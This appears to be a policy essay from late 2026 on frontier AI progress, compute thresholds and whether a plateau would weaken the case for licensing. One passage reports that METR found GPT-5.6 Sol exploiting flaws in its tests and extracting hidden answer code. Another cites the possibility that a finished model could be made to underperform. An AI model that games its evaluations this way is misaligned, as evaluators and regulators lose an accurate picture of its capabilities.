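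Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning techniques. Its earlier analysis split the data at April 2024 instead and found a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), while the trend line predicted 165.3. Comparisons this close need some care because Epoch revises its scores. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 166 in October. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that may account for some of the difference.

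METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On its original set of tasks, that length doubled about every four months. By the spring of 2026 the set was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR cautioned in May that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Cheating also made the results less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to exploit flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

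In November METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are still growing quickly but are getting harder to measure.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the neutral software that the foundation uses to compare developers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That is a very large improvement for six months. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, but it came from a different harness, so comparing it with the earlier scores would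 exaggerate the gain.

Developers continued to release stronger models after October. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and reported that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The leaders remain close together, as Sacks observed in 2025. At a less expensive setting, Fable 5.2 ties with its rivals at 62, according to the blogger thezvi (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

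Progress may also be faster than public models suggest. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including three unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's range for this speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

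Outsiders cannot fully check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Either way, the data do not show a plateau.

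### The evidence against rapid progress

The strongest reasons to doubt benchmark estimates come from data on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

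Some of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold correction leaves the benchmark estimates three or four times too high, so Naam is probably right that they overstate what models can do unaided in a messy workplace.

His evidence on growth is less decisive. In September he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI has since published a longer series, and he now sees growth from June to October, though far slower than the forecasts. Success rates at work can also understate improvement, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the models. Slow growth in success on one company's research tasks would not show that models had stopped improving at other things.

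Models showed a similar weakness on METR's new tasks. METR asked them to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good. Epoch had a comparable result when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff.

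Progress could therefore slow in work that needs judgement while continuing in work that a computer can check. Such a slowdown would do little to reassure a regulator worried about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

Growth may also slow soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that this rate would fall back in 2026 or 2027 as post-training used up more of the computing budget. But threefold growth a year would still be far from a plateau.

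### What would count as a plateau

There was no general plateau in frontier AI capabilities in December 2026. One could come later, and anyone who wants to relax a licensing law on those grounds needs a test that ordinary gaps between releases will not trigger.

Epoch publishes a range in which it expects the next record-setting model to score. If the frontier had stayed at Astra's 166, it would fall below that range in the last week of December 2026, less than four months after Astra's release. Falling below the range would be a useful early warning that progress had dropped below its recent trend, but it would not show that progress had stopped, because a return to 6 points a year would also trigger it.

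A year without progress is not long enough to establish a plateau either. The best score in the table rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. A legislator who declared a plateau then would have seen the record rise by another ten points by September. The scores from that time are uncertain by several points, but the later rise is too large to be an error.

A more reliable test would be a rise of less than 3 points over 18 months, with all scores taken from the same edition of the index. The frontier would gain 21 points in that time at the current pace and 9 at the older pace. No 18-month period since GPT-4's release would have met the test. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, particularly because an index point does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger.

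At least one other measure should level off over the same period, well short of its maximum, because scores on a benchmark that models have nearly solved stop rising even if the models keep improving. The test would also have to include unreleased models, which an outside body would need to see. Otherwise, a pause in releases or a decision to keep the best models for internal use would look like a plateau.

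An average can hide an ability that is still growing. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, where it trailed Fable 5.1. If the general index levelled off while scores for hacking or biological weapons kept rising, the danger that licensing is meant to control would still be increasing.

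## How compute thresholds behave when scaling stalls

Most frontier AI laws use training computation to decide which models they cover. This worked well when developers improved models mainly by using more computation, because the largest training runs produced the most capable models. But in 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 while probably using less training computation. Legislators who set a FLOP threshold are therefore guessing how developers will train future models, and they can be wrong in several ways if progress stalls.

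### The thresholds in current laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 (European Commission, online text of *Article 51*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the duties under both the order and the Act. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, according to two law firms' summaries, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

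| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about its training plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests |
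| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on the model and report serious safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also write, follow and publish a safety framework |

None of these is a licence, because a developer that crosses the threshold takes on more duties but doesn't need anyone's permission to train or release its model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei groups with the California law, are also disclosure laws. But a licensing law could use the same kind of threshold, and Amodei's proposal would let the government block models above such a threshold.

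### Cheaper chips bring more firms over the line

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP of training cost about $70 million. They assumed a developer could rent an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, for $1.80 an hour. Their total implies about 39 million chip-hours, with each chip doing roughly 7×10^14 useful operations a second. They call the rental price optimistic, and the speed looks optimistic too. At 4×10^14 operations a second, the same run would take 69 million chip-hours and cost $125 million. Neither figure includes staff or the experiments before the final run.

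Both figures will fall as chips improve. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $70 million run will cost $7 million after seven years. Many start-ups could afford that, and a law written for a few giant companies would then apply to them too.

The starting price is uncertain. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put it at tens of millions of euros. If the starting price was higher, small firms would still be able to afford a run of this size, but some years later.

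Legislators can slow this drift by adding a cost threshold, like the $100 million minimum training cost in California's vetoed SB 1047. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought 1.4×10^26 FLOP in 2024 and would buy ten times as much seven years later. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger and larger training runs, which spares new firms but may also exempt dangerous models. SB 53's revenue test is narrower, exempting small firms only from the heavier duties.

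### Better algorithms let capable models fall below it

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.1×10^25 FLOP in two years. If it halved each year, the same capability would take 2.5×10^25 FLOP. In either case, the developer would have no obligations under SB 53, although its model would be as capable as those the legislators had meant to cover. The model would still exceed the EU's threshold, but at the faster rate, the computation needed would fall below that threshold about five weeks later.

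Cheaper chips and better algorithms together quickly reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. At the threefold rate and Heim and Koessler's prices, a capability that costs $70 million today would cost about $4 million in two years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that both trends will make many compute-based rules less effective over time.

The two trends also require opposite corrections. A regulator has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve to keep covering models of the same capability, but raise it as chips get cheaper to keep small firms out of the rules. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and point out that cheaper chips do not make a model of a given size more dangerous, so a regulator who raises the threshold only to spare small firms is accepting more risk.

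The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. In practice, the pressure has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

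France and Germany's request fits the critics' claim that these duties burden challengers more than leaders. It also shows that challengers can have government support. California's process is more regular. A state department recommends changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on them.

### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold by 2028. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when the largest models used most of the training compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

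The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the last row counts only models released that year.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

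The medians imply that about 34 models would cross 10^26 in 2028 alone. A law that required only a published report could still work at that volume. A licensing law would require 34 full examinations that year, but qualified examiners are already scarce, and the resulting delays would probably hurt new firms most.

The forecasts are less certain than the intervals suggest. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. But this is a weak test because they had also used data from those years to build the method. Their database includes only notable models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low than too high. However, some of the models they count will never be on sale in Europe or the United States, so the laws there would not apply to them.

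### If the largest training runs stop growing

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which keeps leaders ahead of their followers in compute as well as capability. If the leader trains with 10^27 FLOP, a follower one year behind uses 2.5×10^26. A threshold of 5×10^26 would cover the leader and exempt the follower, and the regulator could maintain that distinction by raising the threshold each year.

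Now suppose the leader's next run is no larger, because more pretraining no longer helps enough to justify the cost. A year later the follower also trains with 10^27 FLOP. Any compute threshold will then cover both companies or neither, and as chips get cheaper more companies will train at that scale.

AI may keep improving even if scaling stalls. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers what happens to the law if pretraining stalls while developers make progress in other ways. When he wrote, several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of training text. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, while leading models used around 15 trillion.

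Caputo argues that growing training runs gave regulators a convenient number for setting thresholds. Because the runs needed enormous quantities of chips and energy, regulators could also see who was at the frontier and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. He expects many more companies to produce frontier models if they can do so by means other than larger training runs. Regulators with few staff would then have trouble knowing which companies to watch. They would probably rely more on the FLOP threshold, because a model is clearly either above or below it, just as it became a worse guide to capability.

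So far this has only partly happened. The methods that produced reasoning models weakened the link between pretraining and capability, but late in 2026 a handful of companies still led the field. Developing the new methods was also expensive, as OpenAI's rising research budget shows. Caputo's warning about thresholds therefore looks stronger than his prediction of a crowded frontier.

### If algorithms stop improving as well

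In a full plateau, by contrast, algorithms would also stop improving. The computation needed for a given capability would stop shrinking, so capable models would no longer fall below the threshold over time. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would mark roughly the same level of capability every year, making it a better measure of danger than it is today.

If scaling stalled, a compute threshold would also become worse at exempting small firms, because chips could keep getting cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a company could reach the threshold for $7 million after seven years, with a model no better than those that had been on sale for years. Under a licensing law, it would need the government's permission to sell a product that its larger rivals already sold. The critics' objection that licensing creates barriers to entry would be strongest in this case.

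The cheap model could still be dangerous. If it could help someone make a biological weapon when it cost $70 million to train, it could probably do so at $7 million, and more companies could build it. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if regulators learned that models of this size posed little risk, or if society became better at coping with them. A plateau would give regulators time to investigate both conditions, but it wouldn't show that either had been met, so the low price alone would be a poor reason to exempt the model.

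### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Legislators could set the threshold relative to the largest training run instead of choosing a fixed number. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator might check the largest existing model every three months and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be much easier for an agency to plan for than a count that keeps rising.

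A moving line also burdens challengers less while training runs are growing. It always covers the leaders, and companies whose runs are less than a tenth the size of the largest are free to catch up. But models can become exempt without becoming any safer. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year, the line will be at 1.6×10^27 in two years, and a new model the size of today's largest will be exempt. Kumar and Manning therefore say that the choice between a fixed and a moving line depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. For biological weapons, absolute capability seems to matter more, because a working recipe still works after a better model appears.

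If the largest training run stopped growing, a threshold set relative to it would stop moving and behave like a fixed one. The number of models above the threshold would also no longer hold steady at about 15 a year. Kumar and Manning get that steady count by assuming that the largest run always takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training computation, so that it grows with the total. If the total grew fourfold while the largest run stayed the same, and developers used the extra computation for more runs of similar size, the count would rise from 15 to about 60 in a single year. The rise would be smaller if they used some of it for research or serving customers instead.

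In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker proposes another kind of moving threshold. She would rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5–10%, comparing general-purpose models with one another and specialised models with others of their kind. The EU similarly sets its poverty-risk line at 60% of median income instead of at a fixed sum.

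An index could include tests of hacking or biology, which would be a clear improvement on computation alone. But a percentile threshold always covers the same share of models, whether all of them are dangerous or none are. A developer could not know before training whether its model would rank in the top tenth, because that depends on what other companies release. An entrant trying to raise money would find this harder to plan for than a fixed threshold.

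### Capability gained after training

Even a well-placed threshold applies to a model as its developer trained it, but people can make the model more capable afterwards. Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains". The simplest is inference scaling, which means letting the model use more computation each time it answers. A user can also build a system around the model, with tools and several copies working together, or give it special resources such as secret data.

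Their examples suggest that such gains can be large. With a new way of combining many attempts, a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for its cyberattacks. Once somebody works out how to build such a system, others can copy the method almost for free.

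*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model below a compute threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its user spends enough on computation when running it. Counting that computation towards the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would then be regulated for some users but not others.

Inference scaling has limits, however. According to the paper, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more computation might be unable to make good use of most of it. The user also pays for the extra computation on every use, while the owner of a better model pays for its training once. Inference scaling is therefore more useful to a state or a large criminal group than to a lone amateur.

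These gains could continue through a plateau. Even if training runs stopped growing and training algorithms stopped improving, a model that passed its tests one year could become dangerous the next because somebody had found a better way to use it. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for individual models and add others, including some for the companies that build models and the cloud services that run them.

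### Whether computation is a good first filter

Hooker objects to compute thresholds even if scaling continues. She argues that no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She cites the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, where the top average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters doubled in about two years, from 38.6% to 77.2%. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM, although it had 4.5% as many parameters.

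Those comparisons are good evidence that training methods improve, but because BLOOM was two years older than Aya, they are weaker evidence that training computation is a poor guide to which models lead at any one time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues instead that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. That was a fair description when GPT-4 led the field, but GPT-5 has since shown that a newer model can lead with less computation.

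Hooker's example from biology is more damaging. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but didn't appear much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material. Hooker adds that the rules leave open basic questions about how to count compute, such as how to treat a model that one company trains and another develops further.

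Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Cohere's policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, also recommends thresholds that change over time. An index of risk could cover smaller models that a high FLOP threshold would exempt, so this isn't obviously a case of a company protecting itself.

Heim and Koessler agree with much of the criticism. They describe computation as a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it predicts how well a model learns its training data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its dangers, and each link is imperfect. But they argue that the alternatives are worse for initial screening. A developer can calculate its training computation before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a developer could make a finished one underperform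 on purpose. They would therefore use computation only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and tests to decide which safeguards each model needs.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies another reason to train with less computation. Heim and Koessler reply that, with any given algorithm, a developer that evades a threshold by cutting its computation also gets a weaker model. Their reply is convincing when the rule only requires companies to publish a report, because a report costs so little compared with a training run that few companies would weaken a model to avoid it. A licence that might delay a model by months would give them a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold.

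One part of Heim and Koessler's defence is out of date. They recommended counting only pretraining, because later stages usually added about 1% to the computation and, in the cases they knew of, at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in computation. Reasoning models have since made post-training much larger and more important. The EU's approach has held up better because *Recital 111* of the AI Act covers all computation used for training, which Heim and Koessler note includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

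*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for duties such as registration, where covering a harmless model does little damage and the government learns who is building what. For rules that prevent a company from releasing a model, the paper recommends carefully weighing benefits against drawbacks and using criteria that can change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and says that computation should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

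A licensing law could work within that limit by using compute to decide who must apply and tests to decide who gets a licence. But every applicant would have to pay for the tests and wait for a decision, including those whose models turned out to be harmless. If training runs stopped growing, this problem would get worse, because cheaper chips would bring in more applicants each year while the threshold became a poorer guide to which models posed a risk.

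The AI Act offers a partial remedy. Crossing its threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer may rebut by showing that its model poses no such risk. Heim and Koessler expect that a developer who succeeds could drop the extra evaluations and precautions. A similar provision in a licensing law would help an entrant with an unremarkable model, provided the regulator decided quickly. The entrant would still have to pay for the evidence, and evidence accounts for most of the cost of drug approval.

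## Whether slower progress weakens the case for licensing

Critics who think a slowdown would weaken the case for licensing expect that, if progress plateaued, licensing would restrict competition more, because more firms could compete with the leaders if the law let them. They also expect it to prevent less harm, because new models would stop bringing new dangers. They are mostly right about competition. The effect on safety is harder to judge, since a plateau would also bring existing dangerous abilities within reach of more people, and it is unclear how far licensing could prevent that.

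### Why the cost would rise

A licensing law does not harm a company that could not afford to compete anyway. Most firms are in that position while each generation of frontier models costs more to train than the last. If the best models stopped improving, the cost of matching them would fall, and the licence would be the only thing keeping some firms from competing.

Companies that already follow the leaders give some idea of how quickly this could happen. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that a company must spend enormous sums to build the best model but can match it cheaply six months later. One reason it gives is that improved methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching the result of a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million two years later. The other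 is that performance rises slowly with computation, so a follower that accepts a slightly weaker model can avoid most of the expense.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that training its V3 model had cost just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that other companies can now repeat the run for about the same price, though those companies would still need engineers who can do it.

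This evidence also weakens part of the critics' argument. If companies can already follow the leaders cheaply, training costs do not keep out every serious entrant today, and a licence could burden followers whether or not progress slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves overtook Google, which in 2017 had looked like the obvious future monopolist.

A plateau would still increase the harm from excluding followers. Today a follower's model is some months behind the best. It can hold down prices for work that last year's best model could do, but customers who need the best model have to buy from a leader. On a plateau, the follower's model would be as good as any other, so excluding it would deprive customers of more competition.

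Goldstein and Salib accept some market power at the frontier as a reward for invention. A leader earns high profits for a few months, until followers compete them away and the leader has to invent something new. They do not discuss licences, but on their reasoning a licence that kept followers out would make those profits last. If progress plateaued, customers would keep paying for those profits and get little new invention in return.

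### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

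The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for licensing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

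Such averages may make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap may also be wider for the most dangerous tasks. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but could not complete the hardest exploits and was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

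If the leaders stopped improving today and followers kept gaining 14 points a year, the current pace of the frontier, they would close an 8-point gap in about seven months. If the true gap is twice as large, they would need about fourteen months. These estimates are rough because followers might slow down too, especially those that train on the leaders' outputs. But the best-funded followers could plausibly catch up within a year or two of a plateau.

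Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why followers do not draw level while progress continues. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training computation, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and gets a better model for a given sum (the performance effect). The leader gains from the performance effect while the follower uses the access effect to catch up, so the leader stays ahead.

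Suppose a leader spends $1 billion and a follower $100 million, and that improvements make each dollar ten times as productive. The follower can now build the leader's old model, but the leader can build one that would previously have cost $10 billion. But if no model can be better than the leader's old one, the leader gains nothing from the improvements and the follower catches up. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling, and give handwritten digit recognition as an example. Software passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, which left little room for anyone to pull ahead.

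Smaller firms would catch up quickly if training methods kept getting cheaper while the best models stayed the same. If training methods also stopped getting cheaper, those firms would have to wait for cheaper chips, and the harm licensing does to competition would grow much more slowly.

### Advantages that would remain without a licence

Critics may still overestimate how much competition a licence would prevent. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) identifies many advantages that large developers have without help from a regulator. A large developer can spread the fixed cost of training over more customers and sell one model for many uses. It employs engineers whose skills are scarce, and it has private data and trade secrets. It may also belong to a company that sells office software or rents out computing power, or have an exclusive contract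 with one. By 2023 Microsoft and Google had begun to build their models into their office software, and each planned to charge businesses $30 per user a month.

Several of these advantages would shrink if progress levelled off. Vipra and Korinek write that computing costs were not high enough to deter entry for long at the performance models had then reached, and that the serious barrier was building larger and more capable models. They also say that engineers who can build systems behind the frontier are much easier to find. Both points support the critics by suggesting that some of the leaders' protection depends on continued progress.

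Researchers disagree about how much of an advantage private data gives. Vipra and Korinek thought conversations with users would help a developer improve its model and attract more users, but that the effect was fairly small. Goldstein and Salib argue that the move to reasoning models has since made user data largely irrelevant.

Control over distribution would probably last longer than a technical lead. A company whose staff already use Microsoft's software may not switch to an equally good model from a firm it has never heard of. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders could keep their customers after losing their technical lead. Vipra and Korinek write that when technology advances slowly and the market grows quickly, early entrants keep their advantage only through special efforts, such as heavy spending on marketing and distribution. The largest developers can afford that spending.

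Repealing a licensing law once progress has leveled off would therefore not be enough to create an open market. It would still help some entrants, because a firm can try to make up for weak distribution by charging less, but it cannot lawfully get around a regulator's refusal.

Vipra and Korinek warn that compliance costs favour large companies, but they still think regulators may need mandatory codes of conduct or even licences to operate, with conditions on safety, prices and quality. Part of their reason is that customers in a concentrated market cannot discipline a bad supplier by leaving. That reason would weaken if a plateau in progress led to many equally good suppliers. Their concern about safety would remain, because the victims of a cyberattack cannot protect themselves by switching AI suppliers.

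### Whether a licence can keep dangerous abilities scarce

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that licensing would reduce the danger much at any speed of progress. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor the data centres where they might train. As training got cheaper, the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, had needed fewer than 400 chips for two months, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would delay the danger by a few years at most.

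Their objection is more convincing for old abilities than for new ones. A frontier training run is too large to hide easily from a regulator, so a licence could control an ability when it first appeared, then lose control as the ability became cheaper to copy. While progress continues, there is always a newer ability for the licence to delay. If progress levelled off, the regulator would have only older abilities to control, and these would become cheaper to copy every year. In this respect, slower progress weakens the case for licensing.

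Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing could make AI more dangerous by concentrating the market. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the access needed to study the models' safety properly.

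The 2025 essay groups licensing with export controls and bans on open-weight models as "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain a powerful technology. It argues that these policies leave society exposed if they fail even once, for example when a thief publishes a model's weights. It favors resilience, which means preparing society to prevent or limit harm when dangerous abilities spread. For hacking, that includes paying people to report flaws and helping defenders adopt AI. For biological weapons, it includes controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which work whether a terrorist learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

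A plateau would make it easier for defenders to prepare, because they would face a fixed set of abilities rather than a more capable attacker every few months. But it would also take away one of their best tools. Pilz and colleagues point out that while leaders stay ahead, they can use their newest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Near a performance ceiling, attackers and defenders would have about equally good models. Large companies could still run many more copies, but defence would depend much more on whether a given ability helped attackers more than defenders. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biological abilities often do, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a poison somebody designed with a weaker one.

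Governments have also been slow to build resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and that existing efforts to help defenders are not enough. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the American federal government finds difficult. If a legislature repealed a licensing requirement and then failed to fund better defences, the public would have neither form of protection.

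The two policies can also work together. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they object to the restrictions that strict enforcement would lead to. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance how far they would go.

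### Why a steady danger may still need controls

Safety advocates can reply that the danger depends on what a model can do, however long it has been able to do it. Airliners fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, and regulators still certify them. A large danger could therefore justify the burden of licensing even if it is steady rather than growing fast.

The rate of progress still affects how much a regulator learns from each examination. When every new model may have abilities nobody has seen before, a test before release can reveal something important. If a tenth company applies with a model much like the previous nine, the regulator will usually learn less from the test. It would still have reason to check the company's safeguards and its security against theft, but a full examination of the model's abilities would be harder to justify. But some testing would remain useful,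 because users could keep finding new ways to get more out of old models.

If progress plateaus, the value of licensing would also depend heavily on whether the weights of a model with dangerous abilities had already been published. Suppose a company applies to sell a closed model that is no better than one anyone can already download. Refusing the licence would protect almost nobody, because a criminal could use the downloadable model instead. But if only four companies have a dangerous ability and all of them guard it, a fifth could do enormous damage by publishing the weights of a model that has it.

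A plateau would probably make publication more likely because more developers could reach the same level. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread as costs fall. Each additional developer might be careless or malicious, or might fail to stop a thief, and agreements to hold back become harder to reach as the number of parties grows. The spread would happen even if progress continued, but on a plateau it would be the main source of new danger. Safety advocates can therefore reply to critics that the same low cost of entry that makes licensing harmful to competition also gives more developers dangerous abilities.

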